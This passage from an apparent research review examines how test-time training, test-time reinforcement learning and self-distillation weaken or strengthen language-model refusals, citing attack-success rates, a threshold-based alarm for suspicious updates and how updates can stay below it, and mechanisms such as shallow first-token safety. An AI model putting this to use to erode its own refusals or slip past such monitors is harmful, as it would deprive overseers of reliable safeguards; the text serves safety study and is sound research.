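Llama3 8B fits this explanation well. After two steps, its refusals of harmless requests fell from 30.0% to 10.2%, and its ASR@10 on the matching harmful requests rose from 0% to 24%. Qwen2.5 7B contradicts it. Its ASR@10 on the harmful requests rose the most of any model, from 6% to 46% after one step, but its refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 2.4% to 6.8%. Llama3 70B also contradicts it, because its refusals of harmless requests fell slightly at every step count while its ASR@10 on the harmful requests did not rise.

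General compliance may therefore be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. The group based their interpretation on all the conditions they tested, and noted that over-refusal fell most clearly when an attacker supplied the training text. The pattern was much less regular when the model trained only on the request.

Some of the fall in over-refusal could also come from broken text, because the judge for this test checked only whether the model had refused, so gibberish would count as a successful answer. The paper applies its validity check to attack success rates but describes no such check for refusals of harmless requests.

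### The missing control

The group concluded from these results that "the act of test-time fine-tuning is itself sufficient to erode safety alignment". The experiment doesn't establish this, because the model always trained on the same request it then had to answer, whether that request was harmful or harmless. The group didn't train the model on harmless text and then ask for something harmful, which would show whether a harmless update weakens refusals.

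The distinction could matter a lot, because training on a question may specifically affect the model's answer to it. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built on this idea in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*. Their method aims to improve performance in specialised fields such as medicine and agriculture when only users' questions are available for training. It does this by lowering the model's perplexity on those questions. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss per token, so a lower value means the text is more predictable to the model. For the earlier prompt about rivers in France, the gradient step reduced perplexity from 10 to about 5.6.

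Hu's group argued that making a question more predictable usually makes its correct answer more probable too. For a question x, an answer y and a small gradient step with learning rate η, their approximation is:

log P<sub>θ'</sub>(y | x) ≈ log P<sub>θ</sub>(y | x) + η ∇log P<sub>θ</sub>(x) · ∇log P<sub>θ</sub>(y | x)

The last term multiplies two directions in the space of weights, one that makes the question more probable and one that makes the answer more probable. If they point partly the same way, their product is positive, and training on the question also makes the answer more probable. The group checked this on Llama-3.1-8B with 400 batches of 50 questions and answers, and the product was positive or zero in 98.75% of cases.

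A harmful request has at least two plausible answers, a refusal and a compliant one, and the formula applies to both. The model becomes safer if the refusal gains more than the compliant answer. If instead one step adds 1 more to the log-probability of complying than to that of refusing, a model with a 2% chance of complying moves to about 5%. Hu's group measured ordinary questions with correct answers, so their result doesn't show which answer to a harmful request would gain more. But it is a reason to expect that training on a harmful request would affect the answer to that request differently from training on a recipe or a grid puzzle.

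A fairly simple control experiment could separate the effect of updating the weights from the effect of training on the harmful request. Researchers would give the model each harmful request under three conditions: with its original weights, after training on unrelated harmless text of the same length, and after training on the request itself. Both training runs would use the same settings and number of steps. If the harmless text weakened refusals as much as the request did, the update itself would be the cause. If refusals were unchanged after training on the harmless text, any weakening would come from training on the harmful request.

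The existing experiment is still realistic for a service that trains its model on every incoming prompt. A user who typed a plain harmful request would trigger exactly the procedure that Antonelli's group tested. The user wouldn't need any special technique or even know that the model was training.

Long documents are the main reason to train on a prompt, but none of the published measurements covers a long, harmless document followed by a short harmful request. For example, someone might upload a 200-page chemistry manual and then ask a dangerous question about it. Nearly all the training text would be harmless. The document could dilute the influence of the request, or it could supply many more gradient steps, each of which might disturb the refusals a little.

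### Harmless demonstrations

Training on demonstrations, as Akyürek's group did with grid puzzles, is closer to ordinary fine-tuning because each example includes an answer. An accidental weakening of refusals would also be easiest to attribute to harmless data in this case, because the examples are separate from the final request.

The closest thing to a direct test is in another part of the paper by Antonelli and colleagues. They designed an alarm that a company could use to detect suspicious TTT requests. To count false alarms, they trained four of the smaller models for five LoRA steps on harmless examples. These came from Alpaca, the collection of general instructions, and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems.

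The alarm uses 100 harmful requests, each paired with a target response that complies. For each pair, the company measures the target's perplexity before and after the update and subtracts the second value from the first. A positive difference means the harmful response has become more probable. The company divides the average difference by the standard deviation of the 100 differences. If the result, called d, exceeds a threshold, the alarm goes off. The group set a separate threshold for each model, between 0.56 and 0.91.

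They tested the alarm on examples they hadn't used to set the thresholds, which left 50 harmless updates per model. The false-positive rate was zero for two of the four models and at most 2% for the other two, so at most two of the 200 harmless updates raised the probability of harmful responses enough to set off the alarm.

This is encouraging, and it is the only published evidence here that combines test-time training, harmless examples and some measure of harmfulness. But the alarm only goes off when a change exceeds its threshold, which the group chose to separate harmless updates from deliberate attacks. Suppose an update lowers the perplexity of the harmful responses by 3 on average, with a standard deviation of 6. Then d is 0.5, below the threshold of 0.56 for Llama3 8B, so the alarm doesn't go off even though the harmful responses have become more probable.

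Conversely, a harmful response may become slightly more probable while a refusal remains much more likely, so users would notice no difference. Only sampling responses can show whether the model refuses less often, and the group didn't report attack success rates for the models it trained on Alpaca and MATH. It already had these models, so the test would have taken little extra work.

Ordinary fine-tuning gives a rough idea of how a few harmless answers affect refusals. As a control in *Attack via Overfitting*, a study of a deliberate attack, Xie, Song and Luo (2025) fine-tuned each of ten models on ten harmless questions with normal answers, on subjects such as practising basketball and cooking dinner. The attack success rate was often close to zero afterwards. For Llama-2-7B-Chat it was 4.42%, or 23 of AdvBench's 520 requests, compared with 35.6% when the same model was trained on all 52,000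 Alpaca examples.

The comparison suggests that a small set of ordinary examples does much less damage than a large one. Xie's group kept the updated weights and tested them on unrelated harmful requests, and none of the TTT experiments did both. However, the 100 examples that He and colleagues selected did far more harm than 100 random ones, so a small set is not always safe, and the ten questions about hobbies and cooking may have happened to be harmless ones.

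*Safety Offset Learning*, by Wang and colleagues, found that training on harmless examples weakened refusals much more when the original model would have tended to refuse those examples. This result comes from deliberately constructed data and hundreds of steps of ordinary fine-tuning, so it may not carry over to a few steps of TTT. If it does, the riskier worked examples would be those on subjects where models are overcautious, such as network security or drug doses. Such refusals aren't rare, since Llama3 8B refused 30% of JailbreakBench's harmless requests before any further training. Grid puzzles would be low-risk because models have no reason to refuse them.

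Nobody appears to have trained a model on augmented examples, such as rotated, recoloured or reordered puzzles, and then measured its refusals. The outcome is hard to predict from the other evidence, since training on many near-identical examples might leave refusals unchanged or might repeatedly push the weights in one harmful direction.

Resetting the weights after each query removes the risk to later ones, so a test would need a single query that contains harmless demonstrations and ends with a harmful request. To isolate the effect of the weight update, it would also need to compare the trained model with a frozen one that sees the same demonstrations in its prompt. Models can pick up a task from examples without any change to their weights, which Akyürek and colleagues call in-context learning, so a series of answered questions might make a model more compliant even without training.

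## What happens when a model trains on its own answers?

Refusals can weaken, strengthen or stay much the same when a model trains on its own answers, depending largely on the prompts. Khattar and colleagues tested this with test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) on five small chat models. Training on mathematics problems alone hardly changed how often the models complied with harmful requests. When the group added 50 harmless instructions to the problems, compliance rose in all five models, by 2 to 16 percentage points. The models trained for hundreds of steps without a reset, so these results are more relevant to systems that keep their updates than to a brief update for one query.

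### From a vote to a gradient step

Suppose a model answers a maths problem 64 times, and 40 of the answers agree. Those 40 get a reward of 1 and the other 24 get 0, so the average reward is 0.625.

Zuo and colleagues and Khattar's group both turned these rewards into updates with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each sample with the others for the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the average reward from each sample's reward and divides by the standard deviation, which is 0.484 here. The result, called the sample's "advantage", sets how strongly the update raises or lowers that sample's probability. In this example, the advantage is +0.77 for a sample that agrees with the majority and −1.29 for one that doesn't.

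The advantages of a prompt's samples add up to zero. If all the samples agree, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. If every sample opens with the same sentence, the updates that raise and lower that sentence's probability cancel out. The reward depends only on agreement, so a common refusal gets the same reward as a common harmful answer.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes two ways for a vote to fail. The model's most common answer may be wrong, or it may lose the vote by chance. The second failure is very unlikely in the example above, but it could matter for requests that a model refuses only slightly more often than not. If a model refuses a request 52% of the time, and all refusals count as one answer and all compliant responses as another, a vote over 64 samples will still favor compliance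 about a third of the time.

If compliant answers slightly outnumber refusals, their lead could then grow as training continues, just as a popular wrong answer becomes more common. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises existing remedies for wrong labels because they do not account for this growth in wrong answers.

### Mathematics with and without instructions

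Khattar's group used two Qwen2.5 models and three Llama models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each on problems from the AMC, a mathematics competition, for 250 steps of eight prompts each. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the loss had no KL penalty, which would have discouraged the models from moving away from their original outputs.

The group measured ASR for the five models on three collections of harmful prompts, giving 15 comparisons. In 13 of them, ASR changed by 3 points or less. In the other two, both on a collection called WildJailbreak, ASR fell by 6 points and by 30 points. The larger fall was for the 3-billion-parameter Llama, which went from 35% to 5%. The group treats this fall as an exception and doesn't explain it. Scores on WildJailbreak may be unstable, because the paper gives the 1-billion-parameter Llama a starting ASR of 20% in one table and 6% in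 another.

Starting scores on JailbreakV-28k, another of the three collections, agree to within a point throughout the paper. The group also used this collection to test the effect of adding 50 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of varied instructions:

| Model | Maths only | Maths and instructions | Change with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 27% → 24% | 27% → 38% | +11 points |
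| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 22% → 21% | 22% → 25% | +3 points |
| Llama3.2 1B | 9% → 7% | 9% → 22% | +13 points |
| Llama3.2 3B | 5% → 4% | 4% → 20% | +16 points |
| Llama3 8B | 1% → 1% | 1% → 3% | +2 points |

Three of these rises are large. The other two could easily be chance, since the ASR of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen varied between 21% and 25% when it trained on maths alone. The table also gives only one figure for each condition, with no spread across repeated runs.

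The runs with instructions lasted 350 steps instead of 250, so that the models would still see enough maths. The 50 instructions made up about three-eighths of the mixture, so a model trained on each of them about 21 times. There was no 350-step run on maths alone, but the extra steps probably don't explain the result, because the models saw fewer maths problems in total than in the shorter runs.

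### Did the reward favour compliance?

Khattar and colleagues suggest that the reward made the models better at following instructions, and therefore more willing to follow harmful ones. The explanation is plausible, since ordinary fine-tuning on harmless instructions can have the same effect. However, it doesn't fit well with how TTRL calculated the reward.

The system used the last token of each response as its label. In a maths solution, this is often the answer. For a prompt like "Explain why leaves change colour", however, it might be a full stop, an exclamation mark or the word "winter". A clear explanation that ends with "Let me know if you have any questions!" could lose the vote to a muddled one that ends with a full stop. The reward for an open-ended prompt therefore depends on how the response ends, which has little to do with how well it follows the instruction.

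Another problem for this explanation is that the advantages sum to zero. If all the samples follow a harmless instruction, training reinforces some and discourages others, but it doesn't reinforce compliance overall. It would do so only if the model sometimes refused the instruction and those refusals lost the vote. The group could check this by counting how often each model initially refused the 50 instructions.

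General damage to the models could explain the rise in ASR for some of them, but not all. All five ended with lower maths accuracy than after training on maths alone. The 3-billion-parameter Llama, which had the largest rise in ASR, fell from 22.0% to 16.9%, below its accuracy before any training. But the smallest Qwen lost only 0.4 points compared with maths-only training, and its ASR still rose by 11 points.

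A control with random rewards could help decide between these explanations. Researchers would train on the same prompts for the same number of steps, but reward randomly chosen samples. If ASR rose just as much, a reward for compliance couldn't be the cause. A test of over-refusal, like the one Antonelli's group ran, could also show whether the models had become more compliant in general.

### Why refusals can win the vote

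Khattar's group also mixed harmful prompts into the maths problems. The attack success rate then fell in 13 of 15 comparisons, stayed the same in one and rose in one. They conclude that TTRL reinforces whatever behaviour is already dominant, so a model that mostly refuses will refuse more.

Their own results show that training a model on its own answers doesn't always strengthen its dominant behaviour. If it did, the smallest Qwen should have become more harmful on one collection, where its attack success rate (ASR) started at 74%. Instead, the rate fell to 0%.

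The group's explanation is that refusals are worded alike. TTRL reinforces the most common label, which may come from a minority of the responses. Suppose a model gives 16 refusals and 48 harmful answers to the same request. The refusals all end with the same stock phrase, while no more than five of the harmful answers share a last token, so the refusals win with 16 votes. Each refusal then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each harmful answer gets −0.58, so the training step strongly favours refusing.

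The labelling rule therefore matters a great deal. In preliminary runs, the group gave every response without a number the same blank label. Refusals sometimes grew even stronger, though not consistently across models and test sets. One possible reason is that refusals rarely contain numbers, while lists of instructions often do.

ASR may have fallen here because the models became worse at giving useful answers of any kind, rather than because they became safer. They began to reuse stock phrases in their maths solutions, and after one such run the 1-billion-parameter Llama solved only 1.2% of the problems, down from 6.2% before training. Attackers can also design prompts that make the same reward favour harmful answers.

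### The case for self-generated data

A model's own answers are already probable under its weights, so they should be safer training data than answers from elsewhere. This argument is strongest for on-policy data, which the model generates again as its weights change.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) uses KL divergence to measure how far the updated model's outputs have moved from the original's. Suppose a model gives a correct answer in one wording 60% of the time, a correct answer in a second wording 10% of the time, and a wrong answer 30% of the time. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps the two wordings in proportion, their shares become 86% and 14%. If the model instead learns from outside examples that all use the second wording, its share becomes 100%. Both models always answer correctly, but the KL divergence from the original is 0.36 for the first and 2.30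 for the second.

The group trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen on maths, science questions and tool use, with either reinforcement learning or ordinary fine-tuning. They then tested it on six benchmarks of other abilities. Both methods improved the new skill, but fine-tuning weakened the other abilities, while reinforcement learning left them almost intact. KL divergence on the new task predicted the decline in other abilities fairly well, with an R² of 0.71 (1 would be a perfect prediction). In a much smaller network that classified images, R² was 0.96.

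Further experiments suggested that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting because it used freshly sampled answers. It preserved old skills even when the model learned only from its correct answers. A method that used fixed data caused about as much forgetting as fine-tuning, even though it also trained the model on wrong answers. Reinforcement learning also kept KL divergence small without an explicit penalty. None of the six benchmarks measured refusals, so the study can't show whether refusals survive as well as other abilities do.

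Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found that a model can forget other tasks even when it trains on its own answers. They compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on two sets of correct answers, one sampled once from the initial model and the other from a much larger Llama. When a 1-billion-parameter Llama trained on general-knowledge questions, its average score on other tasks fell by 34.6 points with its own initial answers, 28.9 with the larger model's answers and 0.3 with reinforcement learning. Sampling new answers from the model at the start of each pass through the data prevented most of the forgetting.

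This result complicates the finding by Fraser's group that a model became much less harmful when it trained on its own answers instead of outside ones. The difference may be small at first in test-time training. The first step on freshly sampled answers is always on-policy, because the weights haven't changed yet. Chen's group made two passes through thousands of examples, so the initial answers had far more time to become outdated.

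Chen and colleagues also found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52. In one run, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen had a KL divergence of only 3.0 but lost 14.0 points on other tasks. In another, the divergence was 25.0 but the loss was only 3.0 points. A small KL divergence on the training task therefore doesn't guarantee that other behaviour is intact.

The paper's tests included two safety datasets, but it reports only an average over all the tasks a model wasn't trained on. A model trained on general knowledge had five such tasks. With an average loss of 0.3 points, it could have lost 10 points on one safety test if the other four tasks had gained a combined 8.5. The average is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a large drop in refusals.

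In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) looked at harmful responses directly. They studied Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters after reinforcement learning on maths or programming, where a program could check each answer. They report that this training maintained or improved safety on five sets of unsafe or sensitive instructions, 1,418 in total. Khattar's maths-only results are similar, although the reward there came from votes instead of known answers.

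Cho's group also offers a theoretical reason. For a given prompt, the change in the probability of a safe response is at most

|Cov(s, w)| / E[w], where w = exp(g/β)

Here, s is the chance that a type of response is safe, g is the chance that it earns the reward, and β is the strength of a KL penalty. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request half the time and β is 1. If only refusals earn the reward, training raises their share to 73%. If refusals and compliant answers are equally likely to earn the reward, the covariance is zero and the share stays at 50%.

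The formula gives limited reassurance about harmless training data. Almost every response to a maths problem is safe, so the covariance is close to zero whatever the reward is. But the theory treats each prompt separately, and the concern is that a training step on a maths problem changes weights the model also uses to answer harmful requests. The theory also assumes a KL penalty, which Khattar's runs didn't use.

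Khattar's runs with added instructions are a clearer counterexample to the general argument. The models sampled new answers throughout training and the learning rate was very low, yet the attack success rate (ASR) rose by more than 10 points in three of the five models. The reward still determines the direction in which a model changes, even though sampling new answers may limit the size of the change.

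### When the model is its own teacher

Self-distillation also trains a model on its own outputs, but without a vote. One copy of the model, the teacher, sees extra context such as feedback or a worked solution. The other copy, the student, doesn't see it and learns to match the probability the teacher gives to every token. The method is on-policy if the two copies are compared on text the student writes.

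Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Denser ≠ Better* that on-policy self-distillation can cause severe forgetting. They trained models on maths, science, tool use and programming in turn. One self-distilled model's score on tool use fell from 48.9% before the four stages to 9.9% after them. A model trained with GRPO stayed above its starting level in every category. They argue that the teacher's extra context can favour a particular line of reasoning or format, which the student then copies token by token even if other answers would be equally good. They did not test whether the training affected refusals.

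A model can also become safer by training on its own answers. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes safety training in which the extra context makes the teacher respond more safely. This method balanced safety and reasoning better than training on a fixed set of the model's own answers. The largest changes came near the start of a response, where a model begins to comply or refuse.

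Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, measured refusals when the context had no such purpose. They trained Qwen3 14B on its own initially safe answers to 20 harmful requests, with feedback from a simulated user who accepted and even praised its refusals. On 440 separate unsafe questions, compliance rose from 31% to as much as 55% with on-policy training and 64% with off-policy training, in which the teacher wrote the text. Training on its own refusals can therefore make a model less safe, although it usually had the opposite effect when refusals won the vote in TTRL.

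The group also trained only on harmless prompts, with a fixed word of praise as the teacher's extra context. In a preliminary check, randomly generated prompts did not weaken refusals. The group then searched for harmless prompts that would. On-policy training on these raised compliance from 31% to 53% for Qwen3 14B and from 26% to 70% for Microsoft's Phi-4 14B. On a second safety test, Phi-4's harmfulness score rose from 4% to 18%, but Qwen's showed no statistically significant rise.

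These figures are closer to a worst case than to an average. The group reported results from the stage of training with the highest combined score on the two tests, and each model had trained for many rounds while keeping its earlier updates. Ordinary users' prompts would probably resemble the random ones more than the ones the search selected, but the search shows that an update can be harmful even when the prompts are harmless and the model's own answers are safe.

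## Why would a harmless gradient step change refusals?

A harmless gradient step can change refusals because a model refuses requests with the same weights it uses for everything else, and the step adjusts those weights only to fit the training text. This doesn't explain how large the change will be or whether it will weaken or strengthen refusals. Researchers have proposed several more specific explanations, mostly for ordinary fine-tuning, so applying those to the one to ten steps of a typical TTT update is an inference.

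### How one step affects the safety loss

Let L<sub>safe</sub> be a loss that measures how reliably a model refuses, such as the average negative log-probability of a refusal to a set of harmful requests. A TTT system takes a step on its own task, whose gradient is g, and the safety loss changes as a side effect. For a small step with learning rate η:

L<sub>safe</sub>(θ − ηg) ≈ L<sub>safe</sub>(θ) − η g·s + (η²/2) gᵀHg

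Here s is the gradient of the safety loss. The dot product g·s multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. To a first approximation, the step strengthens refusals if g·s is positive and weakens them if it is negative. The matrix H is the curvature of the safety loss, or how quickly its gradient changes as the weights change.

If a model has two weights, with g = (1, 2), s = (1, −1) and η = 0.1, then g·s = 1 − 2 = −1, so the first term adds 0.1 to the safety loss. If H is 4 times the identity matrix, the curvature is 4 in every direction and gᵀHg = 4 × (1 + 4) = 20. The second term then adds another 0.005 × 20 = 0.1.

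With a learning rate ten times lower, the first term would add 0.01 and the second 0.001. Direct overlap between the two gradients therefore matters most for small steps, and curvature matters more as the steps get larger. Under this formula, harmless training can also make a model safer. If s were (1, 1), the first term would lower the safety loss by 0.3, which is more than the curvature term adds.

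### The first few words of a response

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. On the 330 harmful instructions from the 2023 fine-tuning experiments, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of Llama-2, which has had no safety training, gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers made every response begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". A model can therefore look safe even if training has changed little more than its opening words.

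The group also compared the next-token predictions of safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with those of their base versions at each token of harmful answers. The KL divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. A likely reason is that people who write training examples don't start a harmful answer and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful continuation that training could penalise.

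Suppose safety training cuts the probability of a compliant opening from 50% to 0.1%, but leaves a 90% chance that a harmful answer follows such an opening. The chance of a harmful answer falls from 45% to 0.09%. If a later update changes only the probability of the opening, raising it to 5%, the chance of a harmful answer rises to 4.5%.

To test this explanation, the group fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on three harmless datasets. They trained it once in the ordinary way and once with a penalty that mainly kept the first five tokens of each answer close to their original probabilities. The table shows ASR, averaged over three runs:

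| Training data | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | First tokens constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 1.5% | 15.4% | 3.2% |
| School maths | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.0% |

This is good evidence that changes to the opening tokens caused most of the damage in Llama-2. However, ordinary fine-tuning on the same datasets raised the attack success rate of a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model by at most about one point, even though its safety training was also concentrated in the first few tokens. So shallow safety training may make a model vulnerable, but it doesn't determine which updates will do damage.

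Safety training can also affect more than the first few tokens of a response. When Qi and colleagues taught Llama-2 to refuse even partway through a harmful answer, it lost less of its safety during harmless fine-tuning. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged version of DPO suppressed unsafe tokens nearly three times as strongly as standard DPO at positions 20 to 100 of a response, averaged over three models.

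If this explanation is right, one to ten steps of training on solved examples could be enough to weaken refusals, because the answers in those examples don't open with refusals and only a few token probabilities need to change. But when a model trains on the prompt alone, the loss covers no response tokens, so the update doesn't directly train the response's opening, and the explanation doesn't account for the large effect Antonelli's group found after one step. The explanation also implies that the change should be concentrated in the first few response tokens, which researchers could check by comparing those tokens' probabilities before and after the update.

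### A general shift towards compliance

Antonelli and colleagues proposed that TTT makes models more compliant overall, which fits some of their models, such as Llama3 8B, but not others. In the simplest version, an update multiplies the odds of complying by the same factor for every request, harmful or harmless.

The average results don't fit the idea that the step lowers the odds of refusal by the same factor for all requests. On JailbreakBench, ASR@10, the share of harmful requests that get at least one harmful response in ten samples, rose from 4.7% to 19.6% after one LoRA step. If the samples were independent and every request were equally likely to get a harmful response, the chance of harm per response would have risen from about 0.5% to 2.2%, which makes the odds about 4.5 times as high. The same factor would have cut refusals of harmless requests from 14.6% to about 4%, but they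 fell only to 13.7%.

This estimate is rough, because real requests vary and one that a model always refuses would hardly be affected, but the gap is large. A general shift should also make harmful compliance highest and refusals of harmless requests lowest after the same number of steps. In the group's averages, harmful compliance peaked after one step, while refusals of harmless requests were lowest after two.

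### A small set of safety-relevant directions

A change to a model's weights has a direction as well as a size, and refusals may depend on only a few directions. Wang and colleagues, who ranked Dolly and Alpaca examples by risk, tested this by comparing a model's original weights with those of retrained copies. Their "danger" directions run from the original weights to copies trained on harmful answers, and their "safety" direction runs to a copy with extra safety training. They then tracked how far Qwen3-8B's weights moved along these directions as it trained on 5,000 harmless Dolly examples.

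The weights moved steadily along the danger directions and hardly at all along the safety direction. As they moved from 0 to 6.0 along the danger directions, a safety score from a separate model fell only from 5.0 to 4.0. The score then dropped below 1.0, even though the weights were moving more slowly. Refusals therefore seem to decline little at first, then sharply once the weights have drifted far enough.

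Some of the overlap with the danger directions could come from the training method rather than from danger. The group built those directions by fine-tuning on written answers, which is also how they trained on Dolly, but they built the safety direction with DPO. Building a danger direction with DPO, or a neutral direction by fine-tuning on other harmless answers, would help separate the two explanations.

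The collapse came late in training, so one to ten steps at an ordinary learning rate should do little harm. A single large step, however, could move the weights as far as all the steps that led to the collapse.

### *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) begins with an argument that harmless training shouldn't move the weights in those few directions. It assumes that the original model is already optimal for safety, which makes the safety gradient s zero and leaves only the curvature term of the expansion. The paper measures curvature with the Fisher information matrix, F, which describes how quickly a model's output probabilities change as its weights move. For a small change Δθ in the weights, the safety loss rises by about ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ.

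If a model has n weights, a change of length η in a random direction raises the safety loss on average by

(η²/2n) × Tr(F)

where Tr(F), the trace, is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Suppose a model has 1,000 weights and the curvature is 100 in ten directions and zero in the rest, so the trace is 1,000. A random change of length 0.1 raises the safety loss by 0.005 on average, compared with 0.5 if the change lies entirely within the ten sensitive directions. In a model with 8 billion weights and the same ten directions, the average rise from a random change is less than a billionth. Random updates to a large model should therefore be practically harmless.

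Real updates aren't random, because the task determines their direction. If the task gradient partly overlaps with the sensitive directions, damage starts immediately and grows with the square of training time. Springer and colleagues concentrate on the less obvious case in which there is almost no overlap at first. They show how damage could still follow under three conditions, which they call the Alignment Instability Condition:

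1. Safety depends on a small number of directions, each with a curvature of at least λ.
2. The part of the first task gradient that lies along those directions is no larger than a small number ε.
3. As the weights follow the task gradient, the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions, with a strength of at least γ.

The third condition concerns the curvature of the task's own loss. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by approximately

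θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −t g + (t²/2)(∇g)g

where ∇g describes how the task gradient changes from place to place. The first term avoids the sensitive directions, but the second term doesn't.

For example, let x be a weight that matters only for the task and y a weight that also affects refusals. Both start at zero, and the task loss is −x − xy. At first, only an increase in x lowers this loss. Once x is positive, an increase in y lowers it too, so training starts to increase y as well. After a short training time t, x is about t and y is about t²/2. If the safety loss is 2y², it has risen by about t⁴/2, so doubling the training time multiplies the rise by 16. The paper's main result is a general version of this example, in which the safety loss grows at least in proportion to λγ²t⁴.

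The result assumes that s is exactly zero, which is unlikely because models that sometimes comply with harmful requests aren't optimal for safety. The paper's weaker assumption also rules out a first-order effect. The mathematics applies only to short training times and smooth losses.

The proof also appears to leave out an error term that could be as large as a constant times t³. For small t, t³ is larger than t⁴ (0.001 versus 0.0001 at t = 0.1), so the error could cancel the predicted growth. The example above has no such error term, but the proof doesn't establish the t⁴ rule for models in general.

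For TTT, the most important idealisation is treating training as a smooth path instead of a series of separate steps. In the example, the first gradient step changes only x, because the gradient's direction can't change until the weights have moved. After k steps, y is about η²k(k − 1)/2. The damage is therefore zero after one step, and about 2,000 times as large after ten steps as after two.

In the experiment by Antonelli's group, the average attack success rate (ASR@10) was highest after a single step. A bend in the training path can't explain damage from the first step, but direct overlap between the task and safety gradients could. Such overlap seems especially plausible when the training text is itself a harmful request.

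Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen and a 3-billion-parameter Llama. A few directions accounted for most of the measured curvature, as the first condition requires. They also scored each fine-tuning update by how much it overlapped with those directions. After full fine-tuning, the score generally separated ordinary harmless datasets from harmful answers and bad advice. But it didn't clearly flag the 100 Alpaca examples that He and colleagues had selected as risky, and it didn't track harmfulness under LoRA, which most TTT systems use.

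A low score didn't guarantee safety either. Full fine-tuning on maths problems, one of the low-overlap datasets, raised Qwen's harmfulness from 1.24 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, not far below the 3.98 it reached after training on openly harmful answers. The group didn't measure γ, which would have required too much computation, or test whether damage grows as t⁴. Their experiments therefore support the idea that safety is concentrated in a few directions but don't show that training paths bend towards those directions.

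The paper describes the damage as "structurally inevitable" under its conditions. But its results show that either those conditions don't always hold or they don't always produce measurable damage. Llama's harmfulness score was 1.11 before LoRA training on maths problems and 1.10 after.

### Recognising harm but not refusing

After an update, a model might still recognise a harmful request but no longer refuse it. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that models learn to represent harmful content during their initial training, and that safety training then links those representations to refusals. They call this link "routing" and argue that harmless fine-tuning disrupts it in the last layers of the network.

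Fine-tuning all the weights of two chat models on 100 Alpaca examples, which took 25 gradient steps, raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. By contrast, *Safety Offset Learning* reports that a similar Llama model remained safe after 300 steps on Alpaca. The choice of weights to train may explain part of the difference, since Guo's group found an ASR of only 2.4% for Llama and 4.5% for Qwen when they used LoRA.

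General damage to the model's abilities may also have contributed to Llama's result. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test where guessing would score 25%, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. Qwen's score fell less, from 74.3% to 69.7%, so its loss of refusals is more clearly specific to safety.

The best evidence for the routing explanation comes from the internal states of a Llama model with extra safety training. The group translated the state at each layer into predictions of the first response token, then compared the scores of typical refusal words and compliance words. Before fine-tuning, refusal words scored higher by the final layers. After fine-tuning, their scores still rose from layer to layer, but the scores of compliance words rose earlier and ended higher. The model still had a signal to refuse, but a stronger signal to comply outweighed it.

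This result also lends some support to the idea of rising compliance, but the group tested only harmful prompts, so we can't tell whether the same thing happens with harmless ones. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) offers separate evidence that a model can represent harm internally without refusing. Researchers could still detect a signal of harm in the model's internal state partway through a harmful response, most clearly when they inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn.

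Some of the other evidence from Guo and colleagues is weaker than it looks:

- They copied the final layer's internal state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the lead that refusal words had held. But very little computation follows the final layer, so this is almost the same as copying the output.
- The curvature associated with refusals rose 11.2-fold in one part of the final layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. The group calculated this curvature from the gradients of refusals, which tend to grow as refusals become less probable. The rise could therefore be a result of the lost refusals instead of their cause.
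- Making responses begin with "I'm sorry" cut ASR from 59.6% to 2.1% in one fine-tuned Llama. A similar opening also made base Llama-2 look safe, so this doesn't show that the effects of safety training had survived.

Retraining gives somewhat better evidence that much of what safety training had taught was still there after the 100-example runs, since ten safety examples brought ASR back to 0%. The group didn't report how well ten examples would work on a model that had never had safety training, and that comparison would make the argument stronger.

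The group also tested whether harmless data must have direct gradient overlap with harmful data to weaken refusals. They used He and colleagues' method to select the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data, then trained Llama on them. ASR still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. Choosing examples with little overlap therefore reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. Gradient projection, which tries to protect refusals by removing the overlap from each update, may also fail to prevent it.

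According to the routing explanation, a few steps of full fine-tuning could sharply reduce refusals while leaving most other abilities intact, and LoRA should do much less damage. Guo's group didn't test full fine-tuning before step 25, but Antonelli's group found similar damage from LoRA and full fine-tuning after a single step. Measuring the refusal and compliance signals after each of the first ten steps would show whether the same mechanism is at work in test-time training.

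### A model built to fail after one update

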